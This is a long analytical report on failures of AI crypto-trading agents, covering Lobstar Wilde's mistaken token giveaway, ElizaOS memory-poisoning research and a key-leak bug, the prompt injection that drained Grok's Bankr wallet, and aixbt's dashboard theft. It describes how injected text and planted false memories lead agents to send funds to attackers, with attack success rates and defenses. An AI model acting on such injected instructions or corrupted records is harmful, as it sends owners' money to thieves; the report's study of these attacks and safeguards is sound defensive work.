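The old conversation was still on disk. OpenClaw's July 2026 documentation, *Session management deep dive*, explains that a reset starts a new transcript and keeps the old one for 30 days by default. In one passage, Pash writes that the agent read these transcripts after the reset. If so, it may have overlooked the earlier balance in them. In another passage, he mentions only his Telegram chat with the agent, which may not have included the wallet checks.

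The agent's habits would have been easy to recover from the transcripts because they showed it repeatedly buying tokens and giving them away, but the gift of 5% of the supply happened only once.

### Why the automatic save did not run

When a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once, OpenClaw runs a hidden turn that prompts the model to save anything important to disk. It then replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. By default, compaction starts after a successful turn if the conversation is within about 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the limit.

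One bad tool name crashed Lobstar Wilde's session, so the conversation never triggered the save. A save triggered by the crash would also have failed, because it needs a response from the model and the provider was rejecting every request. A reliable save would have to run regularly before any crash, or use ordinary software that can copy the facts without the model.

A harness can get an agent's current wallet balance from the blockchain instead of relying on the model's memory. DX Terminal Pro's harness put each agent's holdings into every prompt, but Lobstar Wilde had to decide for itself when to check its balance.

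### Was it really a mistake of fact?

OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, instead attributes the transfer to a misread request. According to Pash, the agent understood the request but got the quantity wrong.

An X user cited by ForkLog (2026) suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a raw number from its software and sent 52.439 million. Prices at the time roughly fit this theory, since a thousandth of the holding was worth $250 to $450. But the agent sent its whole balance, which would be a coincidence unless the misread number was the balance itself. Pash's explanation directly accounts for the agent sending everything, and he had access to the logs. Both explanations could be partly right, because an agent that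 read 52 million as 52 thousand would have found it believable that its balance came from a $300 purchase.

Some traders suspected a publicity stunt. Pash benefited from the attention, and outsiders can't check the agent's private reasoning. The crash is easier to believe because OpenClaw released a fix for this kind of failure the next day, but the fix doesn't prove the transfer was accidental.

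If the transfer was accidental, the agent was wrong about a fact, and a coherent agent with the same false belief would also have sent all the tokens. Giving money to strangers isn't incoherent either, because small gifts could help the agent reach its goal of becoming a millionaire by attracting attention and fees.

### How much the tokens were worth

| Source of the figure | Value |
|---|---|
| The agent's post on X, and ForkLog | $250,000 |
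| SolanaFloor | $441,000 |
| Pash | About $450,000 |
| What the recipient received for them | About $40,000 |

The estimates may differ because they use prices from different times. ForkLog values the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them and $440,000 when ForkLog published its article. The second figure is close to the one SolanaFloor gives for the transfer itself. The agent's post is a poor source in any case, because the agent wrote that it had meant to give $4 when the request was for 4 SOL, about 80 times as much.

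The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and received 9% to 16% of the estimated value. A token's quoted price reflects recent trades, which may be small, and too few people were willing to buy 5% of the supply near that price. If the agent had sold the tokens just as quickly, it would probably have received a similar amount.

The tokens had also cost the agent almost nothing, because strangers had given them to it. Apart from the $300 purchase, the mistake did not reduce the $50,000 that Pash had put in.

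### A fix for the crash, but not for the transfer

Pash wrote that the bug behind the crash had apparently been fixed recently and that he was running an older version of OpenClaw. He probably meant a change in version 2026.2.22, which OpenClaw (2026) released on February 23. If so, the fix came out a day after the crash, and he could not have installed it in time.

The code change, OpenClaw's *Agents: validate persisted tool-call names*, discards any tool call whose name is longer than 64 characters or contains unusual symbols. It can also discard calls to tools the agent doesn't have. The software checks names both when it saves a conversation and when it reloads it, so it can repair a session that already contains a bad name. With this fix, Lobstar Wilde would probably have kept its conversation, including the information about its holdings.

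The release notes describe the fix as a way to stop repeated errors from model providers, so the developers do not seem to have been responding to the lost tokens. The fix places no check on transfers, so an agent that lost track of its balance for another reason could still give everything away. The same release added an automatic updater but left it off by default, so operators who never update would keep the old bug.

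OpenClaw does not appear to have added a save before a crash. According to its July 2026 documentation, the automatic save still runs only before compaction. The developers instead made damaged conversations easier to recover. OpenClaw's *Transcript hygiene*, from May 2026, describes software that repairs a broken session file before loading it and keeps a backup of the original.

OpenClaw also has an optional feature that saves part of a conversation when an operator resets it. OpenClaw's *Session Memory Hook* explains that the feature copies the last 15 messages by default into the agent's notes. It doesn't need a working model, so it could have run when Pash started the new session. OpenClaw had documented the feature by early February, but Pash doesn't mention whether he had turned it on. It might not have helped anyway, because it copies messages between the user and the agent, whereas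 a wallet balance would normally appear in the result of a tool call. The agent had also received the tokens days earlier, so any messages about them might not have been among the last 15.

An agent can lose its conversation without crashing. According to the July documentation, OpenClaw by default starts a new session with the first message after 4 a.m. each day. A proposed change, OpenClaw's *fix: trigger session-memory hook on idle and daily session resets*, would make the session-memory hook save messages at these automatic resets too. In the May 2026 release, the hook still saved them only at manual resets.

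Pash's account ends with general advice, including checking a balance before and after a transaction. He doesn't report giving the agent a spending limit or adding a check on its transfers. According to SolanaFloor, he had argued that developers should shape an agent's personality and motivations rather than tell it what not to do.

### Did the agent learn from the loss?

Pash pointed out the mistake to the agent, which then posted about it, so the loss was at least in its current conversation. He doesn't mention whether the agent wrote a rule about checking balances into its files. Without one, the next reset could have erased the lesson, just as the last one erased the agent's memory of its balance. Unlike most trading lessons, this one would have taken only one loss to learn, but the agent still had to store it somewhere that would survive a reset.

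The agent kept sending money, paying strangers about $500 each to complete tasks such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It turned down three people who had faked their evidence. None of the accounts mentions another oversized payment.

That is weak evidence that the agent had learned anything. After the mistake, it had no LOBSTAR left, so if it bought $500 worth and then checked its balance, the balance would equal the purchase and the same faulty procedure would produce the right payment. The error would be expensive again only if the wallet built up another large holding that the agent forgot about.

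### Why the wallet grew

The recipient's sale pushed down the price of LOBSTAR, but according to Pash, within an hour the coin's total value was higher than before the mistake. People came to laugh at the agent, and some traded the coin. SolanaFloor reports that within 24 hours LOBSTAR's total value reached about $13 million, with about $42 million in trading. By the end of the day, the wallet that had started with $50,000 held more than $300,000.

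Trading fees could plausibly explain most of that increase, since a gain of $250,000 is about 0.6% of $42 million. But Pash doesn't break down the balance, and some of the fees must have arrived before the mistake. The coin was already attracting attention by then, so nobody can say how much the wallet would have grown without the publicity.

Capital moved toward Lobstar Wilde after it failed. Under market selection, capital should leave a failing agent, but that assumes the agent's income depends on the quality of its decisions. Lobstar Wilde earned fees from other people's trades, and the fee was the same whether they admired it or thought it was an idiot. Pash therefore had little financial reason to shut it down, and if anyone had trained the agent on its income that day, it could have been rewarded for making spectacular mistakes in public.

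This case is unusual, and it became well known because the mistake was so large and so funny. An agent whose losses go unnoticed, and that has no coin paying it fees, doesn't recover its money this way, and some agents discussed later did lose their funding. Attention can also fade quickly. SolanaFloor reported that Lobstar Wilde was still active at the end of that weekend, but what happened to the agent and its money afterward is unclear.

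## ElizaOS: corrupted memory and the path of a framework patch

Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens because its memory lacked a fact. An agent can also lose money when someone plants a false record in its memory. Researchers from Princeton University and the Sentient Foundation demonstrated this in 2025 with ElizaOS, an open-source framework for building agents that can hold wallets, trade and post on social media. In one test, a false record inserted through the chat service Discord later caused an agent on X to send another person's transfer to the wrong address.

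ElizaOS also shows clearly how developers respond to problems, because the project publishes digests of their chat. In December 2025 the developers learned that some versions let outsiders read agents' private keys. They had apparently already corrected the immediate mistake, but almost a year later the documentation still described servers as open to anyone by default.

### How an ElizaOS agent works

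An operator describes the agent's personality in a character file, which the harness uses in the prompt. The operator then adds plugins for the services and blockchains that the agent should use. Zellic, a security firm, divides the framework into four parts:

- Clients read and send messages on services such as X and Discord.
- Providers supply current information, such as the time or the contents of a wallet.
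- Actions define what the agent can do.
- Evaluators track progress toward goals and build long-term memory.

ElizaOS keeps private keys away from the base model. To make a payment, the model calls a plugin that handles the transaction. But the plugin relies on the model to judge whether the payment is legitimate, so someone who deceives the model can get money out of the wallet without seeing the key.

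By early 2025, ElizaOS bots together managed more than $25 million, according to the project's own figure, cited in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025).

### A memory that outsiders can change

In the version studied, an ElizaOS agent kept a single history shared across all its users, sessions and platforms. The history survived restarts, and the harness regularly put it into the prompt so that the agent could correct mistakes and apply what it had learned.

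Patlan and colleagues write the information the model sees at time $t$ as

$$c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the user's request, $d_t$ is outside data such as prices and web pages, $k$ is fixed background knowledge and $h_t$ is the stored history. After each exchange, the harness adds the new conversation to $h$. Ordinary prompt injection changes $p$ or $d$, so its effect may end with that exchange. If the false text gets into $h$, the harness can put it in front of the model again and again.

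The researchers began by using ordinary prompt injection to get an agent to send 0.001 ether to an unauthorized recipient, first on a test network and then on the real Ethereum network. The attack failed when the prompt warned the agent that outside text was data, not instructions. But it succeeded despite the warning when the agent's history contained a recent genuine transfer by its owner, which apparently made another transfer look normal.

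They then put false records into the shared history. A record that entered through one platform changed what the agent did on another, for a different user. In a separate test, they edited an agent's database directly, and the agent redirected a legitimate transfer. Both tests ran on test networks, so nobody lost money.

This is a serious problem for adaptation through memory, because a lesson about a past loss is useful only if it lasts, applies to new situations and influences the model. A false record with those properties can do lasting damage. One theft might also make the next easier, since the software would record the theft as a completed transfer, and the study found that past transfers can make malicious ones seem routine. This is an inference from the study, which did not measure the effect.

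As with Lobstar Wilde's mistaken balance, acting on a false record doesn't show that an agent's preferences are inconsistent.

### What CrAIBench measured

To compare defenses, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated tasks based on actions that ElizaOS plugins offer. Each attack case includes false text meant to make the agent do something other than what the user asked, such as trade a different token.

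| Area | Available actions | Tasks | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic blockchain operations | 9 | 32 | 64 |
| Trading | 13 | 94 | 470 |
| Group votes and digital collectibles | 11 | 40 | 151 |
| Total | 33 | 166 | 685 |

Most of the tasks take several steps. The researchers ran these with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, placing the false text either in data the agent retrieved or in its memory. The more capable models resisted both kinds of attack better. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, attacks through retrieved data almost never worked, but attacks through memory still worked 55.1% of the time.

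Both versions used the same core text, but the researchers wrapped the retrieved version in more persuasive language, so the setup did not favor the memory attacks. The models seem to have given the same claim more weight when it appeared in their own history.

The 55.1% figure does assume that an attacker has already corrupted the memory, because the benchmark inserts the false record itself. A real attempt could fail before that point. But a false record that does get in can affect every transfer until someone removes it. If each transfer had an independent 55.1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of five would do so is

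$$1 - 0.449^5 \approx 98\%.$$

All four models were several generations old by late 2026, and current ones may do better. But the more capable of the four had a much smaller advantage against false memories than against ordinary prompt injection, so it would be risky to assume that newer models have solved the problem.

### Warnings, confirmation and retraining

The researchers tried two kinds of protective prompt. One warned the agent not to follow harmful instructions from its memory or tools, and the other told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. Both often stopped attacks through retrieved data. They gave some protection against crude false memories but much less against ones that resembled something the user might want.

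Asking the user for confirmation helped little because the agent would ask for permission but still fill in the attacker's address, as d'Oleire Uquillas explains in *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, an article for Princeton's AI lab. A user who checked only the amount would approve the theft. Confirmation would probably work better if separate software showed the user the actual recipient, for example in a phone notification. Patlan and colleagues suggest this, but regard it as a last resort because it removes much of the benefit of automation.

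Retraining worked much better. The researchers fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on 3,000 ordinary requests and 2,199 blockchain requests to which they had added false memories. They then tested it on the benchmark's single-step tasks, with 121 attacks through memory.

| Result | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 85.1% | 1.7% |
| Cases in which the model did what the user wanted despite an attack | 44.6% | 85.1% |

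Successful attacks fell from 103 to two. Protective prompts stopped only about 30% of the attacks on this test and made the model less useful under attack.

The evidence covers only one small model and simple tasks, and the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test. Even at a 1.7% failure rate, an agent with a corrupted memory that made 50 independent transfers would more likely than not send at least one to the wrong place.

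Fine-tuning also trains the model to rely less on some of its stored memories, which could make it slower to use a true lesson. The fine-tuned model completed 87.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original, but the researchers did not test whether it could still learn from a past loss.

Patlan and colleagues recommend combining better training with memory systems that keep users' records apart and check that nobody has tampered with them. ElizaOS's developers have partly addressed the separation by adding database controls in version 1.6.5 that can restrict which records each user reaches, according to NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.6.5*. These controls might stop one user's false record from affecting another user. The release notes don't connect this work to the study, and one entry implies that operators can leave the separation off.

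### A flaw that exposed private keys

The December 2025 flaw involved conventional server software, not the model's judgment. Operators usually give a server its private keys and passwords through settings called environment variables. ElizaOS was meant to store these secrets encrypted, but from version 1.6.4 it also copied them into its unencrypted settings.

ElizaOS servers also answered requests from anyone unless the operator had set an access token, which works like a password, and the setup program did not ask for one. Together, the two weaknesses let outsiders read the secrets of any affected server they could reach over the internet.

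Zellic had already found two flaws in ElizaOS early in 2025. It had expected AI agents to bring new types of bug, but these were conventional bugs in new places.

### The fix came before the warning

The developers seem to have corrected the copying mistake before they understood how much it exposed. According to a digest of their December 10 chat (elizaOS, 2025), a developer with the screen name Stan introduced the mistake and corrected it about two and a half weeks later. The correction appeared in a test version, 1.6.5-alpha.8. The stable version 1.6.5 was available by December 8, and its release notes don't mention exposed secrets.

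On December 10 another developer, jin, reported the results of a security audit done with Claude. Stan and a colleague then traced the problem through earlier versions and found the change that had fixed it. The fix had therefore been available to operators for at least two days without their knowing they needed it.

In its update for the week of December 9 to 15, elizaOS (2025) told everyone on the affected versions to upgrade immediately. In a newsletter, elizaOS (2025) also advised operators to set an access token and choose their own encryption salt, a value the software uses to encrypt secrets. Operators who had not chosen a salt were using a default.

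In a report dated December 11, elizaOS (2025) listed secrets still exposed in the project's current code as the most urgent problem. One remaining fault was that the server encrypted its secrets before adding the environment variables, so those variables stayed unencrypted. According to a developer update from elizaOS (2025), the team had corrected the order by December 16.

The correction took longer to reach a stable release. According to Aikido Intel's security advisory *@elizaos/server is vulnerable to Protection Mechanism Failure* (2025), the ordering fault affected every server version from 1.0.0 to 1.6.5, and version 1.7.0 fixed it. An operator who followed the December notice and installed 1.6.5 would still have had the fault, although an attacker would have needed access to the stored or transmitted data to exploit it. Aikido Intel's *@elizaos/cli is vulnerable to Insufficiently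 Protected Credentials* describes a separate, low-risk leak of environment variables, which version 1.7.2 fixed.

### Authentication remained optional

The developers also agreed to make the access token mandatory unless an operator explicitly turned it off for development work. In another December update, elizaOS (2025) promised this for "an upcoming release". Of the proposed changes, this one would have most helped operators who don't read security notices, because new servers would have blocked unauthorized users by default. It would also have limited the damage from any future mistake in how the software stored secrets.

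The change does not appear in the January 2026 release notes, NewReleases' *github elizaOS/eliza v1.7.1*. A November 25, 2026 copy of *environment variables*, a page in elizaOS's official documentation, still says that servers require no token by default and that this leaves their API open to the public. It urges operators to set a token in production. The developers may have made the change without updating the page.

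It is unclear why the developers took so long to keep the promise. They were also building a much larger login system, which was still awaiting approval on December 16, and may have put off the simpler change until that system was ready. They did make security reviews more routine in version 1.7.1, which added Claude-based security jobs to the automated work the project runs on its code.

### Was there a loss before the fix?

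None of elizaOS's accounts of the flaw mentions a theft, so the repair was probably preventive. Theft was possible, though, because a live site called Otaku was exposing raw private keys on the public internet until one of the developers made an emergency fix.

The lack of a reported theft is only weak evidence that nobody copied a key. Copying a key doesn't change the wallet, and a thief could wait months before using it. By then, the owner might not connect the loss to an old software flaw. If someone has already copied a key, upgrading won't protect the wallet, so the operator also has to move the money to a new one and replace any exposed passwords. The weekly notice told operators to upgrade but didn't mention replacing keys.

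Two other security incidents that month involved different systems. Someone put cryptocurrency-mining software on the project's website, probably by exploiting an outdated software package. A user claimed that the site for swapping the project's old token for its new one had been hacked and that money was missing. Moderators said they were looking into it. Neither incident shows that the framework flaw cost an agent money.

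If nobody stole anything, the repair did not depend on a weak agent losing to competitors. The audit was closer to the self-inspection that Omohundro expected of AI, except that a person ran the AI tool and other people decided what to change.

A theft through this flaw would not have involved any decision by the agent, so better judgment or more consistent preferences could not have protected the wallet.

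### How far the patch could reach

A framework fix reaches running agents only when their operators install the new version, and any plugins or private modifications have to work with it. The December notice has no estimate of how many servers had the flaw or how many operators upgraded. The $25 million figure doesn't help much, since it measures money rather than installations and dates from months before the flaw.

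Operators also had a reason not to upgrade. Version 1.6.5 changed the database layout, and some users reported errors when their agents tried to save memories. In the update where they promised mandatory authentication, the developers suggested temporarily going back to version 1.6.4 with some database corrections, although they also identified 1.6.4 as the version that had introduced the leak. An operator who followed the suggestion could have restored the agent's memory while exposing its keys, unless the server had an access token. The team had released database fixes by December 16.

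Plugins can also delay a patch. Maintainers of outside plugins have to keep up with framework changes, and in the December 16 update they were urged to rebuild their plugins against the latest version. If an essential plugin doesn't work with the new release, an operator may stay on the old version of the framework.

Forks, which are copies of the code that other people develop separately, get a fix only if someone adds it. In August 2026, one copy of the elizaOS code on GitHub still had installation instructions from a much older version, though that doesn't mean anyone was using it to run an agent.

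Versions before 1.6.4 did not contain this leak, so operators who had not updated avoided it. However, they kept the older encryption fault, and their servers may also have been open by default. The operators who updated most promptly in November were exposed to the new leak, but they were probably also among the first to receive the correction.

By 2026 the project had grown beyond a framework for developers, and the main elizaOS code repository included an app, a command-line tool, cloud services and the project's own plugins. The company can update its own servers without waiting for each operator, so hosted services could get patches to agents much faster, but they would also spread mistakes faster.

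### Removing an action, checking it or changing the reasoning

After a loss or a near miss, developers can change what an agent can do, add a check on its actions, or try to make the model decide differently.

| Type of patch | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action | A wallet plugin that can receive money but not send it | The agent can no longer make payments |
| Check an action | Software that allows transfers only to approved addresses | Someone has to approve each new recipient |
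| Change the reasoning | Warnings in the prompt, or fine-tuning | The model may still make the mistake |

Removing an action the agent doesn't need is the most dependable choice. DX Terminal Pro's agents could swap tokens but not withdraw money, so a false memory might have led one to buy a bad token but could not have made it pay a stranger. Patlan and colleagues object that such limits would make many ElizaOS agents less useful. This is fair for agents that have to pay people, but an agent that only trades loses very little.

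A check can block a bad transfer whatever the model outputs, but only if the check uses reliable information. If the software took its list of approved addresses from the agent's memory, a false record there could defeat the check. So could an attacker who was able to edit the list. Developers can also remove a check by accident, as Bankr's developers did when they left a safeguard out of a rewrite.

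Warnings and fine-tuning preserve the agent's abilities and may help in situations that the developers didn't foresee. Of the three types of patch, only these two could make the model itself more coherent. But the fine-tuning in the Princeton study was meant to teach the model which records to trust, and the study did not check whether the model's preferences became more consistent.

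## Bankr and the Grok wallet: a safeguard lost in a rewrite

On May 4, 2026, about 3 billion tokens of the memecoin DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000, left a wallet tied to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Untrusted text had passed from Grok to Bankr, an AI service that could spend from the wallet. Bankr's developers had blocked this route in March 2025, after a smaller loss, but left the block out when they later rewrote their agent.

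The argument from competition requires a correction to last. This one disappeared by accident, and neither the agents' memory nor the market replaced it.

### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr lets people trade, send money and create tokens by writing requests in ordinary language. Its bot on X, Bankrbot, acts on posts that tag it, and Bankr automatically creates a wallet for any X account that interacts with it. Grok replies publicly to people who tag it, so a stranger could influence what Grok posted, and Bankrbot could treat the post as a command from a wallet's owner.

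On March 7, 2025, a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankrbot created it, according to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025). Grok's wallet did not hold enough of Bankr's token to qualify for a launch, so someone from Bankr's community sent it the missing amount. Users then got Grok to launch 16 more tokens.

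OECD's *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions*, another entry with an AI-generated summary, describes Grok as exploiting a loophole to create a wallet. The Block gives a more believable account, in which Bankr's software made the wallet, as it did for everyone, and people supplied the requests and the missing tokens.

DRB's total value reached $38 million within three days, according to *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025). Grok's wallet counted as the token's creator, so it received a share of the trading fees.

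### The first loss and the first fix

Later on March 7, a user persuaded Grok to hand over about 4 ether of those fees. Bankr's co-founder, who goes by Deployer, then announced Bankr would stop responding to Grok to protect its future fees. Deployer told The Block that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

The Block and ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* present the block on Grok mainly as a response to the unintended tokens. Peaster connects it to the lost ether, which fits Deployer's stated reason better. The tokens and the lost ether probably both influenced the decision. The developers responded within a week.

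The block stopped Grok's posts from spending the money, but fees kept arriving. By March 13 the wallet had collected more than $500,000, and soon afterward Peaster put the fees since the first loss at over $600,000. More money would therefore be at risk if the block were lost.

### The rewrite and the second loss

The old block was a rule hardcoded in the software, so it did not depend on a model's judgment. In CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Deployer says the block was meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another, and that the developers did not carry it over into the latest rewrite. CryptoSlate doesn't date the rewrite, so the wallet may have been exposed for days or months before May 4.

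Estimates of the loss vary with the price of DRB. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $174,000 when they left the wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives $200,000.

The recipient quickly sold the tokens. DRB's price crashed and then recovered to its usual level, according to a Cryptopolitan article that MEXC republished. The article also reports that Grok's wallet got all the money back, as ether and USDC, a token that tracks the dollar, but Deployer put the returned share at 80%. The DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, used the same figure even though it disputed much of Bankr's account, so 80% is probably right.

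Some reports called the other 20% an informal reward for finding a bug. The task force disagreed, calling the whole episode theft and saying that the attacker had offered to return 80% only after the community obtained his personal details. Deployer left the 20% for discussion with DRB's holders.

It is also unclear what the 80% is a share of. If it is a share of the sale proceeds, the wallet may have recovered less than 80% of the tokens' quoted value, because a large sale pushes the price down, as it did with Lobstar Wilde's tokens.

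### Why memory and the market did not replace the block

Bankr put the lesson from March 2025 into its code as a rule. No published account suggests that the harness kept a record of the first loss to show Grok or Bankr's agent before another payment. Later versions of Grok may have learned about the episode from news articles in their training data, but that is a poor substitute for a rule that runs on every request.

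Bankr's model also had little basis for catching the mistake, because the command came from the account entitled to control the wallet. Refusing it would have required treating Grok's posts as possibly containing a stranger's wishes, and the rule that had handled that risk was missing. Like Lobstar Wilde's mistake, the transfer is not evidence of incoherent preferences.

No human owner was watching the Grok wallet. Deployer said, according to CryptoSlate, that whoever controls an X account controls its Bankr wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI did not control this one. BeInCrypto adds that the wallet had no administrator at xAI. A human operator might have moved the remaining funds somewhere safer after losing 4 ether in 2025.

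Market selection didn't help either. Grok's wallet, like Lobstar Wilde's, earned trading fees regardless of how well anyone protected its money. Customers could have left Bankr for a safer service, but they had no easy way to see that a rule was missing from its private code, so they could react only after the second loss.

Outsiders already knew about the general danger of prompt injection. On February 15, 2026, less than three months before the transfer, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *Bankr x402 SDK* (2026) rated another Bankr component as high risk. The component passed ordinary-language requests to software that could make payments, and its documentation gave no method for separating trusted instructions from outside text. The audit covered different software, so it would not have revealed the missing block, but it suggests that the problem was not a lack of awareness of prompt injection.

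### What a regression test would have changed

A regression test is a small program that recreates an old failure and checks that it has not returned. Developers usually set these tests to run automatically whenever they change the code. Bankr could have written one that sent its agent a simulated request for a payment from Grok's account and failed if the agent prepared a transaction. The rewritten agent would have failed this test before release, and someone would have had to restore the block or deliberately ignore or delete the test.

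Without a test, the block could survive only if the people rewriting the agent knew about it, understood its purpose and remembered to copy it. That is a lot to expect more than a year after a small loss. A working block is easy to forget because it produces no errors or complaints, and removing it produces none either until someone exploits the gap.

The accounts of Bankr's response mention a stronger block but no regression test, though Bankr may have added one privately. If it already had such a test in 2025, the developers must have either dropped it along with the block or released the new agent even though the test failed.

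If a test checks a particular function in the old agent, developers will probably delete the test when they remove that function in a rewrite. A test that supplies a message and checks only whether money would move can run on both the old and new versions, as DX Terminal Pro's saved market situations did.

One run is enough to test a hardcoded block, but not a warning in a prompt, which a model may follow on one run and ignore on the next. If the model fails in a fraction $p$ of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ independent runs is

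$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With a 2% failure rate, 50 runs would reveal the problem about 64% of the time and 150 runs about 95% of the time. Even then, the test would cover only the messages the developers had thought to include.

A regression test also protects only what the original fix covered, so a test that mentions only Grok would pass even if every other chatbot on X could trigger the same kind of payment.

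### One route or a class of failures?

After the May loss, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account, which closes the route that outsiders had used twice. But the block doesn't protect the wallets Bankr creates for other X accounts, some of which may belong to bots that write posts at strangers' request.

Deployer also pointed owners to optional controls that limit what an API key (a password that lets a program use an account) can do, restrict which internet addresses can use it, or turn off payments triggered by replies on X. BeInCrypto describes these controls as newly introduced, CryptoSlate as already available. An April 2026 copy of Bankr's *Safety & Access Control* already includes read-only keys, so at least some of the controls were older.

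Only the last of these controls addresses what happened, because the command arrived through X, not through an API key. That control is optional, so it would have protected Grok's wallet only if somebody had logged in and changed the setting, and no one manages that wallet.

By mid-May, Bankr had documented a much broader protection. Unless the owner changes the settings, the software rejects any transaction that is worth more than $500 or would bring the total leaving the wallet in 24 hours above $500. It also rejects a transaction if it can't find a price for the token. A program that has only an API key can't change these limits.

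| Protection | On by default? | Would it have stopped the May transfer? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block on Grok's account | Yes | Yes | Other bots that repeat strangers' text |
| Switch that disables payments from X replies | No | Yes, if someone had turned it on | Requests that arrive another way |
| Limits on API keys | Varies | No | Requests that don't use a key |
| $500 spending limits | Yes | Yes | Smaller payments, and wallets with higher limits |
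| List of permitted recipients | No | Yes, if the recipient was not on it | Harmful payments to listed recipients |

At BeInCrypto's valuation, the May transfer was almost 350 times the default daily limit, so someone who stayed within the limit would have needed nearly a year to take the same amount from that wallet. But the limit applies to each wallet, so an attacker who could reach 1,000 wallets could still take up to $500,000 in a day. It is also unclear whether Bankr applied the default to wallets that already existed, including Grok's.

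In *How Grok got prompt-injected*, Rivera Campos (2026) separates the injected text from a second failure, excessive agency, which means giving an AI system more power than its task requires. The block on Grok addresses prompt injection for a single account, while spending limits address excessive agency for any account that keeps them on and also protect against mistakes. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, uses the Grok and Lobstar Wilde transfers to show that software can compare a payment with a registered limit or list of recipients without determining how, or whether, someone persuaded the agent.

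Better models could close some of the remaining routes. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model control of a test wallet and planted misleading instructions in six of ten tasks. Opus resisted five of the six and Haiku three. Both proposed sending money to the same fraudulent service. A list of permitted recipients stopped that payment, but in a scripted version of the case, two forms of a check based on a language model's judgment allowed it. The test was small, and the researchers told the agents they were using a test network, which may have made them more careful. Still, it supports keeping a fixed check even when the model is usually right.

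Bankr had another security failure in May. An attacker got into 14 wallets, and the company paused transactions and promised to repay the owners, according to BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached*. Bankr was still investigating when the article appeared, so the breach isn't evidence that the Grok repair had failed.

The spending limits may also last longer than the 2025 block, which was part of the agent that the developers replaced. Bankr enforces the new limits when it broadcasts transactions, a step that requests from chat, agents and other programs all have to pass through, so the developers could rewrite the agent again without touching that code. A rewrite of the broadcasting software could still remove the limits, so a regression test would be useful there too.

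## Capital leaving failed agents: aixbt, ai16z and agents that pay their own costs

The tokens of two famous crypto agents, aixbt and ai16z, lost more than 98% of their value between early 2025 and late 2026. Most of that value was never money the agents could trade with, and there is no good evidence in either case that capital moved from a bad trader to a better one.

Some newer agents must pay for their own computing and stop when they run out of money. Losses affect these agents far more, but published results cover only a handful of them.

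### Selling a token doesn't empty the agent's wallet

Trading losses and withdrawals reduce the balance of an agent's wallet, but sales of a token named after the agent do not. If a holder sells $100 of the token, the buyer pays the $100 and the agent's balance doesn't change.

A falling token can still affect the agent indirectly. If the agent's wallet holds some of the token, the wallet loses value. A team that pays its staff by selling tokens can afford fewer staff. But if the agent earns a fee on every trade, as Lobstar Wilde did, heavy selling can bring it money.

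Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026), in *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, compared treasury results with token holders' results for 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain. By the end of February 2026, the projects' treasuries had gained $34.3 million in total, while the 925,323 wallets that had held their tokens had lost $191.7 million. Truth Terminal's token holders made money overall even though its treasury lost money, while Aiccelerate DAO's holders lost heavily despite a treasury gain.

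These figures are rough because Yu and colleagues worked from daily balances, and so counted every incoming transfer as a purchase and every outgoing one as a sale. A treasury that moved tokens to another wallet after their price had risen would appear to have sold them at a profit.

### aixbt after the theft

aixbt is an AI agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets on X. On March 18, 2025, it sent about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000, to an attacker. According to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025), the person who runs the account, known as 0rxbt, said that someone had broken into the agent's dashboard and that the loss was "not a result of agent manipulation". The article also reports that the agent sent the money in response to two malicious replies. Both can be true if the intruder used the dashboard to feed the replies to the agent.

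aixbt ran on Virtuals Protocol, not ElizaOS, and the published explanation for its loss concerns the dashboard. Some accounts wrongly blame corrupted ElizaOS memory, but the memory attacks on ElizaOS described earlier were research experiments.

The team paused the dashboard, replaced the servers and moved the agent's keys. These changes count as developer patches, and they would make another break-in harder without changing how the agent makes decisions.

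The token fell more than 21% that day, to about $0.094, which implies an earlier price of about $0.12. With about a billion tokens in existence, the drop cut their total quoted value by roughly $25 million, about 250 times what the attacker stole. But the token had already fallen about 87% from its January peak of roughly $0.94. By November 14, 2026, it was worth $0.0125, according to CoinMarketCap's *Latest aixbt (AIXBT) News Update* (2026). The drop on the day of the theft was less than 3% of the dollar decline from the January peak to that price.

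Little evidence suggests that users left for good. Yu and colleagues counted 421,080 holders at the end of November 2025, and CoinMarketCap showed about 425,000 in 2026. The agent was still posting in February 2026, when LunarCrush recorded 472,600 followers. However, the holder counts include addresses with only a few cents' worth of the token, and many people may not bother to sell after a 98% fall.

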